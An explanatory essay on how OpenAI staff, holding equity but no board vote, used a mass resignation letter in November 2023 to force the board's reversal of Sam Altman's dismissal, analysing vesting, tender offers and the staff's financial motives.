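# Employee equity and mass resignation threats as a check on AI company boards

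## Boards, staff shares and share sales at AI companies

The staff of an AI company can have power over its board of directors without having a vote on who the directors are. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter (the November letter) threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days of his dismissal. OpenAI paid its staff partly in employee equity, a stake in the company that gains or loses value as the company does. The directors had no duty to protect that value, because OpenAI had what can be called a mission board, whose legal duty is to a stated public purpose and not to the owners' profit.

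### What a board can and cannot do

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint, oversee and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, which a court will enforce. Shareholders who think the directors have failed can sue them or vote them out.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue over a breach, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned *Harvard Law Review* chapter, explains. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation made the directors the nonprofit's only members and gave them the exclusive right to elect and remove one another, as Fried and Reiter (2026) note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. Under the bylaws, a majority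 could remove a director by written consent, without a meeting or warning.

A board cannot make people work. American employees can generally resign when they like, and California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that bar former employees from joining a competitor. If the staff leave, the directors still control the company's contracts and trained models, and they can sue anyone who takes trade secrets. But the chief executive they appoint needs people who can run and improve those models, and few people know how.

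### OpenAI's structure in 2023

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power or researchers they wanted. They created a for-profit company under the nonprofit, moved most of the staff into it, and let investors and employees hold stakes in it. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and listed the rules meant to keep financial interests from taking priority.

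The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where stakeholders' interests might conflict with the mission, including votes on payouts to staff. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its Charter, a statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI printed this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

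Later versions of OpenAI's structure kept the mission ahead of profit. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter whose backers included former OpenAI employees, quotes Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress that the "Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." Its follow-up reproduces the for-profit company's operating agreement, under which the company's duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

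By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49 percent of the operating company. Employees and other investors held their interests through a holding company that the nonprofit also controlled. None of these holdings came with a vote on the nonprofit's board. On the morning of 17 November 2023 that board had six members. Three ran OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three came from outside: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation.

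On paper it would be hard to insulate a board more thoroughly. Whether that was wise is in dispute. Fried and Reiter call such directors "agents without principals" and argue that people who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little, hurting investors and their own mission together. The Not for Private Gain signatories regarded the nonprofit's control, and a duty that the attorneys general could enforce, as the main protection the public had. Both sides were writing about the board's legal position, though, and its practical position was weaker. Altman once told an interviewer that without Microsoft's servers OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed, a remark that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites as a sign of how much leverage a supplier had. The staff were at least as hard to replace. (OpenAI has since changed the ownership side: in October 2025 everyone's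 stake became ordinary stock, while the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

### Employee equity, vesting and the profit participation unit

Young companies offer equity because researchers with scarce skills can demand more than a startup can afford in cash. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's equity pay at an average of about $1.5 million per employee, with a total cost of 46.2 percent of annual revenue.

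Most technology companies give employees shares or the promise of shares. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually a period of employment. Before 2025, OpenAI instead gave staff profit participation units (PPUs), each a claim on the for-profit company's future profits. Sherwood News compares them to the "profit interest units" that some other companies use.

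Employees came to own their PPUs gradually, through vesting. Grants in the industry usually vest over four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months and then a quarter of the grant vesting at once. OpenAI did not drop this first-year wait, called the "cliff", until December 2025, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025), a report for the equity-software company Carta.

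If an engineer joins with a grant worth $1 million on such a schedule, vesting monthly after the cliff, $375,000 of it has vested after eighteen months and $625,000 has not. If the company's value has tripled by then and the stake has risen in proportion, the vested part is worth $1,125,000 and the unvested part $1,875,000. An employee who resigns normally keeps what has vested and gives up the rest, so a rising valuation increases the amount lost by leaving.

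OpenAI's profit cap limited first-round investors to 100 times the money they put in. Someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $100 million, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. Each later holder's cap was negotiated, and OpenAI expected the multiples to fall. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post compiling public information, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". It also cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling in about four years.

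It is much less clear how the cap worked for staff. Employees put in labour, not money, so "a multiple of the investment" has no obvious meaning for them, and the 2019 announcement gave no figure for employees. The forum post does not resolve the question either. This may not matter much here, because the cap applied only once a holding had grown enormously. Below that point, a PPU gained and lost value with the company much as a share does, and the cap gave staff no protection against a fall. The cap therefore limited how much employees could gain at the mission's expense if the company was vastly successful, but it did little to make them indifferent to a board decision that might halve the company's value.

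### How a tender offer works

An employee could get money from a PPU either by receiving a share of OpenAI's profits or by selling the unit to someone willing to wait for those profits. In 2023 OpenAI was losing money, so it had no profits to distribute.

Staff at a listed company can easily sell their shares on the stock market on most days of the year, but staff at a private company have very little ability to turn their shares into cash (liquidity). Their contracts commonly require the company's consent to a sale, or give it a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares at the price an outsider has offered. In practice, the approved way to sell is through a tender offer, an arranged sale in which holders may sell at a set price within a set period. CTech, a technology news site, describes such sales as a common way for private companies to get cash to employees without the complications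 of going public.

The company decides who can sell in a share sale, how much, at what price and to whom, according to Allocations, a firm that serves private investors. The buyers pay the sellers, so the company raises no money. Buyers accept this because the sale may give them a way to invest in the company. The venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz both invested in OpenAI by buying employees' stakes.

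Companies negotiate the price of a staff share sale with investors. According to The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* (2023), OpenAI spent months negotiating with investors before the sale it completed in early 2023, while also talking with Microsoft about billions in new funding, and the resulting price valued the company at about $27 billion. OpenAI had some 400 employees then. A later sale, at $210 a share, matched the valuation in the latest funding round (Fortune, 2024). Either way, the price depends on what outside investors believe about the company's future, including who will run it, and they can ask for a lower price or withdraw until they have signed.

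OpenAI employees did not often get the chance to sell shares. The company had held three sale rounds by June 2024, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2024): one in mid-2021, one between April and June 2023, and one from November 2023 to March 2024. An employee who missed the first had to wait almost two years for the second. The third, at an $86 billion valuation, was pending when the board dismissed Altman, and it closed late, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) confirms.

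Eligibility to sell mattered as much as price. Former employees could typically sell only months after current ones, and the early rules penalised people who had joined a competitor. In June 2024, OpenAI told staff that it would treat current and former employees equally from then on. Before that change, people who resigned could lose their unvested units and have to wait longer to sell their vested ones.

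### Exit, voice and the route around the vote

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard terms for two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to goes wrong. Exit is leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee finds another job. Voice is staying and trying to change things by complaint, protest or proposal. Exit is powerful, but managers learn little from it beyond the fact that someone was unhappy. Voice gives them more information, but it takes effort, can invite reprisals and usually needs many people to act together when each would prefer to let others take the risk.

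Hirschman also saw that exit and voice interact. An organisation may decline faster when its unhappiest members leave, because it loses their voice as well. But a threat to leave can make their other complaints much harder to ignore. A mass resignation threat is voice of this kind, and it succeeds if nobody has to leave.

The threat's effect then depends on whether the directors believe it, which depends in turn on each employee's outside option, the best alternative the person has if they leave. Equity gives staff a strong reason to object when a board lowers the company's value, but it also makes resigning expensive, which ought to make the threat less believable. The engineer above would forfeit $1,875,000 by walking out, and few people do that over a disagreement about management. But if the board's decision has already halved the company's value, the forfeit is down to $937,500, and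 another employer need only match that. If everyone else seems about to leave, the unvested units may soon be worth nothing, so an employee gives up almost nothing by resigning. Each signature on a joint threat therefore reduces what the next signer stands to lose, so staff need to know what their colleagues intend. Hirschman later adopted the term "horizontal voice" for this kind of talk among members, which he treated as the precondition for addressing those in charge.

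*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but then gave large profit interests to employees and suppliers they could not do without. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as shareholders do but, unlike shareholders, can cripple the company by withdrawing. Employees on plain salaries would tend to prefer a stable employer, whereas equity gives them a share in the gains from risk. This mechanism is plausible, but the chapter acknowledges that it is speculative as an explanation of November 2023. OpenAI employees' equity shows that they had a financial motive, but not whether they acted on it. They might also have backed Altman after his dismissal out of loyalty, because they thought the directors incompetent, or because they believed the mission was safer with him in charge.

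The purple box does not settle the question either. By signing, staff accepted that they might lose their whole stake for the sake of the mission, which limited what they could claim from the company but not their freedom to work elsewhere. Staff have no formal vote over a mission board, so it remains to be explained how they can overrule it and whose interests that serves.

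## OpenAI staff against the board in November 2023

The November letter appeared less than three days after Altman's dismissal at noon on Friday 17 November 2023. Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the charitable mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his claim. The exhibits contain much more about what executives texted one another than about what ordinary engineers were thinking.

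### From the dismissal to Microsoft's offer

Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley all signed the decision to remove Altman on Thursday 16 November. That night they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. According to GeekWire, a technology news site whose reporter reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, the directors told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday and immediately published a blog post saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Murati phoned Microsoft, the largest investor, to give it ten to fifteen minutes' warning.

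At a 2 p.m. staff meeting, Sutskever took questions and defended the decision. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues report in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'* that some of those present were thinking of earlier arguments over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. By Friday night, Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had resigned. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

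Over the weekend the protest moved to X, where employees posted hearts to show that they wanted Altman back, and hundreds pasted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) likens this to a copy-and-paste "I'm Spartacus". Posting a heart committed nobody to anything, but this public form of horizontal voice let employees see how many colleagues felt as they did before anyone asked them to threaten to leave.

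Microsoft was meanwhile preparing a place for OpenAI's staff to work. On Saturday evening its chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith wrote that the company's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

The directors also looked for alternatives, and that weekend they discussed a merger with Anthropic, under which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI. Toner testified that this was "an option worth considering", according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, and he recalled that the talks ended almost immediately, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger would have given the board managers and researchers who already knew how to build large models, to replace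 those it would lose if the staff left.

By midday on Sunday, Altman and Brockman were back at OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Murati, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap wanted the board to resign, according to a Bloomberg report that the user mirzap copied into a comment on the forum Hacker News. The directors had therefore lost the support of senior management within two days. The talks stalled over who would sit on a new board.

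That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. They said they stood by the dismissal "as the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Shear promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days and to keep talking with employees. Before the stock market opened on Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new research team at Microsoft (Fortune, 2023).

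### What the staff wrote

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprints the letter in full. The signatories argued that the directors had put OpenAI's success at risk by the way they dismissed Altman and removed Brockman. They wrote that this conduct showed the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI".

Staff also criticized what the directors had done since firing Altman. They complained that the board had never supplied written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests, and wrote that the company's leaders had come to think the directors were negotiating in bad faith. They objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days. They also reported that the directors had told senior managers that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission".

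The signatories argued that the board had not backed up the allegations against Altman, but they did not say the allegations were false. They did not mention their pay or the pending share sale. They also did not make an explanation a condition of staying, so by Monday an explanation alone would not have met their terms. The complaint about Murati left out her own role. Toner testified that Murati had been unwilling to continue as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and had not understood that her own support was what would legitimise it.

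Staff demanded that all the current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor had chaired Twitter's board, and Hurd was a former Republican congressman who had earlier sat on OpenAI's. Only OpenAI's directors could elect directors, so the staff needed the four they wanted to remove to appoint successors before leaving. Otherwise, nobody would have had the authority to bring Altman back.

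The letter made the threat in two sentences that do not quite match. In one, the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary run by Altman and Brockman. In the other, they wrote, "We will take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign". They set no date, and nobody resigned by signing. This made the letter easy to sign, because someone who did not want to work at Microsoft could sign and decide later. The directors therefore could not tell from the number of signatures how many people would leave.

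The remark about destroying the company came from Toner. In Sutskever's account, the executives told the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembered her wording as even more direct than the letter's version. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but in November 2023 the answer was "definitely 'No' for me".

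Toner's reply was a defensible statement of a mission board's duty. OpenAI existed to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and closing the company could conceivably serve that purpose better than letting the wrong person run it. But the staff had told investors and customers for years that OpenAI's work was the mission, and they took the remark as proof that the directors did not care about the work or the mission.

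### Who drafted it

On the morning the letter came out, Shontell wrote in Fortune (*The OpenAI saga is far from over*, 2023) that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft it. She did not name the firm or say how she knew. The story is plausible, since Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive Capital had all invested heavily in OpenAI under Altman and could not invest in his new team if it was part of Microsoft. But it rests on one journalist's report, and it is unclear whether the firm wrote the text or suggested a few changes.

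The trial exhibits are better evidence of who was directing the campaign. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep Altman's "hand" off artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was trying to build. Altman was therefore discussing when to use the letter, which was meant to reinstate him, before it became public. Murati was its first signatory, and on Monday she called it "our petition" in a text to Scott.

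McCauley's testimony suggests that Altman and Brockman had also been rallying staff directly. In a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026, she said the directors had heard reports that the two men were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She did not claim to have heard such a call herself. Scott's email instead describes employees approaching Altman and Brockman, though both accounts could easily be true.

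OpenAI's senior managers organised the letter, with Altman's knowledge and possibly an investor's help, so it was not a spontaneous petition from ordinary employees. But nobody could force more than 700 people to sign it, and their reasons for signing cannot be inferred from who wrote it.

### The count

In the first reports, Neowin put the number of signatories at nearly 500 of more than 700 employees, and Shontell put it at over 500 of about 700. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* updated its count through the day, from more than 650 at 11:45 a.m. to more than 700 at 2:11 p.m. and 737 of 770 at 6:58 p.m. A Financial Times report, published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, gave 747 of 770 by the end of Monday, citing people with direct knowledge. Other tallies end at 745.

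The reported figures differ mostly because journalists counted at different hours, and partly because they used different sources and workforce sizes. For example, 500 signatures are 71 percent of 700 employees but only 65 percent of 770. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023), published on the Tuesday, reports "at least 725", which is consistent with 747. Field, writing in 2026, reports more than 750 "within days". On any of the later figures, between 94 and 98 percent of the staff signed.

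The order in which people signed is more informative than the final total. Someone who signed when there were fifty names took a real risk, because the board might have survived and held it against them. Once 700 people had signed, the board could not punish anyone for signing, and the few who had not signed were conspicuous. The last couple of hundred signatures are therefore weak evidence that those employees were ready to leave.

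### Why the threat worked even if it was a bluff

Hundreds of employees cannot ordinarily resign together, because each has to find a new job, the jobs are at different companies and start on different dates, and the team that made each person valuable breaks up. Microsoft's offer removed these obstacles by letting OpenAI's whole staff move to one employer with the same managers and colleagues. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so they could start immediately.

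Money also mattered, because anyone who left OpenAI would give up unvested equity. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff and match their pay and unvested equity. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, though senior researchers would have received far more and many others far less.

The staff had less assurance of jobs at Microsoft than this figure suggests. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) noted on Monday evening that Microsoft had not commented on plans to hire everyone, and the clearest public statement of the promise was the staff's own letter. Best of AI, summarising interviews by Business Insider, describes the commitment to match pay as verbal and adds that some employees doubted it. The staff did have other options. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's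 chief executive, offered to match the full cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, including those on American visas, for whom quitting is otherwise risky.

Some of the staff later admitted that they had not wanted to go to Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a Business Insider interview in which a former employee, still in touch with colleagues, called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". The directors did not call the bluff, though on Monday they apparently meant to. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the board was prepared to test employees' willingness to quit.

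A little arithmetic shows how hard that would have been. Call the chance of a mass walkout *p*. Let *H* be the value a director puts on holding out successfully, with Altman gone and the staff still there. *E* is the value of holding out and ending up with an empty company, and *C* is the value of conceding. Holding out is the better choice only if

*p* < (*H* − *C*) / (*H* − *E*).

Suppose a director rates *H* at 100, *C* at 50 and *E* at 0. With these invented numbers, the director should hold out if the chance of a walkout is below 50 percent. Someone who suspected a bluff might well have held out.

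Toner's remark is in effect a claim about *E*. If an empty OpenAI is better for the mission than one under Altman, *E* is higher than *C*, and even a sincere threat to leave cannot move the board. That was a strong position until Microsoft made its offer. After that, an exodus would have let Altman continue the work with largely the same people at Microsoft, which owed nothing to OpenAI's mission and already had rights to its technology. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella made this point at the trial, saying that if OpenAI imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear." For a director who wanted Altman kept away from advanced AI, having him at Microsoft was arguably worse than having him back at OpenAI under supervision. If *E* falls to −50, the same director should give in once the chance of a walkout reaches one in three.

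Concessions from the other side, such as an inquiry into Altman's conduct or a seat for one of the old directors, had a similar effect because they made conceding less bad for the board. If they raised *C* from 50 to 70, a one-in-five chance of a walkout would be enough to justify conceding.

The threat to resign could sway the directors even if they doubted that all 747 employees who signed the letter would leave. Few people could train OpenAI's largest models, and some of them had already resigned. Losing another fifty of them might have been as bad as losing most of the staff.

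Each day spent waiting to find out also lowered *H*, the prize for holding out. On Monday rivals were recruiting OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI's customers were contacting Anthropic and Cohere, another language model developer. Investors were exploring legal action. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money and appeared intended to put pressure on the board.

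The people leading the revolt also had reasons to fear delay. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement that would hold the team together, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been staff leaving for Microsoft's competitors. A threat to leave together loses its value if people start leaving separately, so neither Murati nor Microsoft wanted anyone to leave too soon.

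Sutskever's signature was one of the two that did the most damage to the board. He had cast one of the four votes against Altman, and staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides. On Monday he signed, writing on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Neowin reported that he also said he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do what he could to reunite it. The three remaining directors still had a majority, but they had lost their only colleague who worked at OpenAI and the one the researchers respected. On Monday morning, Murati told Scott that they were close to getting the board to resign. Scott asked whether it was for real this time, and she gave Sutskever's signature as her reason for thinking so.

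Murati's own signature hurt the board in another way, because she had supplied much of its evidence.

### Why the board did not explain itself

The board's case against Altman was much longer than its blog post. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Murati had supplied most or all of its screenshots. According to a passage from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which Reece (2025) quotes on his blog, the directors felt they could not reveal her as their source. They had counted on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive.

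The best defence of the directors' silence is that an executive who reports on the chief executive in confidence needs to know that the board will not expose her. If it had, no one at OpenAI would have confided in it again. The directors also had a reason to keep the matter secret before the dismissal. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Their complaint was hard to put in a press release because it was about many small incidents over years, and any single example would have looked too trivial to justify the dismissal.

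Nonetheless, the board's silence harmed it badly. The staff knew only that four people, three of whom did not work there, had removed a popular chief executive at the height of the company's success and would not say why. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear answer either, and called the board's handling of the affair "amateur city". On Monday, Shear announced that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*). That ruled out the explanation most likely to win over employees who had joined OpenAI for its mission, and Shear offered no other.

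Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, told Abrams and Williams that a board like OpenAI's should be protected from outside pressure, but that it also had to tell employees why an unpopular decision was right for the mission. The directors could have followed both pieces of advice if they had prepared. Before dismissing Altman, they might have asked Murati to support the decision publicly or hired the independent investigator. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

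Publishing the evidence on Friday might not have saved the directors. Sutskever admitted under questioning that he had not checked several stories in his memo with the people they concerned, saying, "It didn't occur to me." Toner acknowledged at the trial that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side. If they had published the memo, Altman's allies would have found those gaps within hours, and Murati might have disowned it.

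Even the best-informed employees signed the letter. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati knew its contents because she had supplied much of them. On Sunday night she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". If the full case did not keep either of them on the board's side once the company seemed about to collapse, it is hard to believe that a summary would have kept several hundred others. An early explanation might have slowed the revolt, split the staff and given Shear another week. I would not claim more than that, and the staff would still have had financial reasons to want Altman back.

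### The settlement

Late on Monday Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that "intense discussions" were continuing and asked them to be patient. On Tuesday the talks turned to who would sit on a new board. Staff had no representative in the talks. Altman negotiated and checked candidates with Microsoft by text. Nadella answered "No" to one candidate, and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another.

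Altman eventually proposed a board of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor overseeing an investigation into the dismissal. Smith objected that Altman's future would then depend on Summers, whom he considered mercurial. Altman replied that he would accept it: "it's bullshit but i want to save this". OpenAI announced his return late on Tuesday 21 November in California, which was already Wednesday on the East Coast.

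Fortune (2023) called this the board's "capitulation", and *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) credits the threat of a brain drain and Nadella's job guarantee with ending the affair. They are right on the main point. Altman was chief executive again and Brockman was back at the company. In two days, staff with no vote had helped to remove Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, three of the four directors who opposed them, and almost nobody had to resign for good.

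But the directors won some concessions in return for giving in. Staff had demanded in their letter that all the directors resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Of the two new directors the staff had suggested, Taylor and Hurd, only Taylor joined. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat, so Altman answered, at least on paper, to three directors who could dismiss him again. He also had to accept the inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

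These conditions make it hard to say how much of the result was due to the staff. The board held out for a day after nearly everyone had signed the letter, while investors threatened to sue and Microsoft controlled the servers, and it settled only when it had terms it could accept. The investors probably would not have succeeded alone, since the company's structure was designed to withstand them and they had been pressing the board since Saturday without result. The staff's threat probably made the board's position untenable, while Altman and Microsoft decided what replaced it.

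Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified in 2026 that the new directors had worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors they replaced.

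## The $86 billion share sale and the reasons staff signed

Campbell had signed the November letter anyway, as had Sutskever and Murati, who together had given the board most of its evidence against Altman. People who distrusted him evidently had their own reasons for wanting him back. Money is the obvious one to check first, because OpenAI was due within weeks to complete a sale that would let employees sell part of their equity at about three times the previous price.

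### The tender offer

In September 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was discussing a share sale at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. By 19 October, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares* (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, 2023) put the figure at $86 billion. OpenAI was losing money and on course for about $1 billion in annual revenue, so investors were offering about 86 times annual sales, based almost entirely on what they expected the company to become.

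Thrive Capital led the group of buyers. The Information reported that the group would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and "conceivably more", from employees or other investors. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's firm, had committed about $100 million before the dismissal.

On 17 November the share sale was in its final stages and due to end in early December, but Shontell noted that the buyers had not yet wired the money. By Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected no sale, or a sale at a lower price. That night the same reporters heard that the sale looked safe because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Monday, when both men appeared to be joining Microsoft, Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. He returned late on Tuesday, and the sale was on again at $86 billion.

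The sale's prospects therefore improved and worsened with Altman's. This is good evidence that investors would not have valued OpenAI at $86 billion with Altman gone and the staff in revolt. It is weaker evidence of how much Altman himself mattered to them, because his return also brought back Brockman and kept the researchers from leaving, and the buyers may have cared mostly about the team.

The buyers completed the purchase in early 2024, a couple of months late. Bloomberg gave the final valuation as $86 billion, while The Business Standard's *OpenAI valued at $80 billion after deal, NYT reports* gives a slightly lower figure from the New York Times. At either valuation, the dismissal delayed the sale but lost the sellers little or no money.

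### What a stake was worth, and who could sell

A few weeks after the revolt, Business Insider interviewed current and former OpenAI employees about it. According to Sohail's summary in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, they said base salaries typically started at $300,000 and a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, with some people getting much more.

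Suppose an engineer received a $2 million grant at the price of the previous sale, in early 2023. The New York Times put the valuation in that sale at about $29 billion (The Information's figure was $27 billion). Suppose also that the grant vests evenly after the first year, that each unit gains value in proportion to the company, and that OpenAI's profit cap is too far off to matter. At $86 billion, the grant is worth

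$2 million × 86 / 29 ≈ $5.9 million.

Half of the grant, just under $3 million, vests after two years. But nobody who joined on such a grant had been at OpenAI for even a year in November 2023, so under the one-year cliff this engineer did not yet own any units.

Asplund, in *OpenAI governance by force*, an analysis for the investment research firm Sacra, calculates that investors who bought in the 2021 share sale had made 4.3 times their money at the $86 billion price, which implies a valuation of about $20 billion in 2021. The table compares an engineer who joined in November 2021 with the engineer discussed above, each with a $2 million grant.

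| | Joined November 2021 | Joined early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation when granted | $20 billion | $29 billion |
| Whole grant at $86 billion | $8.6 million | $5.9 million |
| Vested in November 2023 | $4.3 million | nothing |
| Not yet vested | $4.3 million | $5.9 million |

Asplund's own estimate is higher, at roughly $8 million of units to sell for an engineer with two years at OpenAI. That is close to the full value of the 2021 grant in the table, so Asplund presumably assumed a larger grant or counted unvested units.

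The sale could not have paid everyone sums like these. If the buyers had stopped at $1 billion and bought only from the 770 current employees, the average payout would have been $1.3 million. Former staff and earlier investors could sell too, so the average for current employees was probably well below that. Payouts were also likely to be very uneven. In at least two of OpenAI's first three sales, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees up to $2 million, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars in shares* (2024). A hundred early employees selling $10 million each would have used up the entire $1 billion.

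Most of the signatories probably could not sell anything. *ChatGPT’s One-Year Anniversary* (2023), an Observer article, reports that OpenAI had about 770 employees, more than double the number at the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. More than half the staff had therefore worked there for less than a year when the letter came out, and the units they had received on joining had not begun to vest. Some of these units would have begun to vest by the time of the delayed sale in 2024, but OpenAI may still not have let the staff sell them. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the next sale was open only to people who had received their stock more than two years earlier. About 400 current and former employees qualified, when OpenAI employed over 2,000 people.

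Saving the sale therefore cannot have been the direct motive for most of the 747 people who signed. The valuation mattered to far more of them. The $1 billion sale covered only about 1.2 percent of the company's supposed value, but its price would have applied to everyone's units, including unvested ones. The engineer who joined in early 2023 could expect no cash in December but stood to lose $3.9 million on paper if the valuation fell back to $29 billion, and all $5.9 million if OpenAI collapsed.

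### What staff said about money

The most direct evidence of a financial motive comes from the Business Insider interviews. DailyAI quotes one employee who said that Altman was "not the best CEO, but millions and millions of dollars and equity" were at stake. There is little reason to doubt this account, since people seldom invent a motive that makes them look worse. But this is one anonymous employee out of 770, and everyone interviewed had chosen to talk to a reporter, so the interviews show that some staff signed for the money but not how many.

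The financial motive also depended on what staff thought Microsoft would pay. If Microsoft replaced everything they gave up, they would not lose money by moving. On the Monday, the semiconductor analysts at SemiAnalysis thought it probably would. Their *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* predicted that key employees would swap their "now worthless" units for Microsoft stock, in packages above $10 million for people who had been at OpenAI for several years. Some employees doubted that Microsoft would replace everything, particularly the equity they would lose by leaving.

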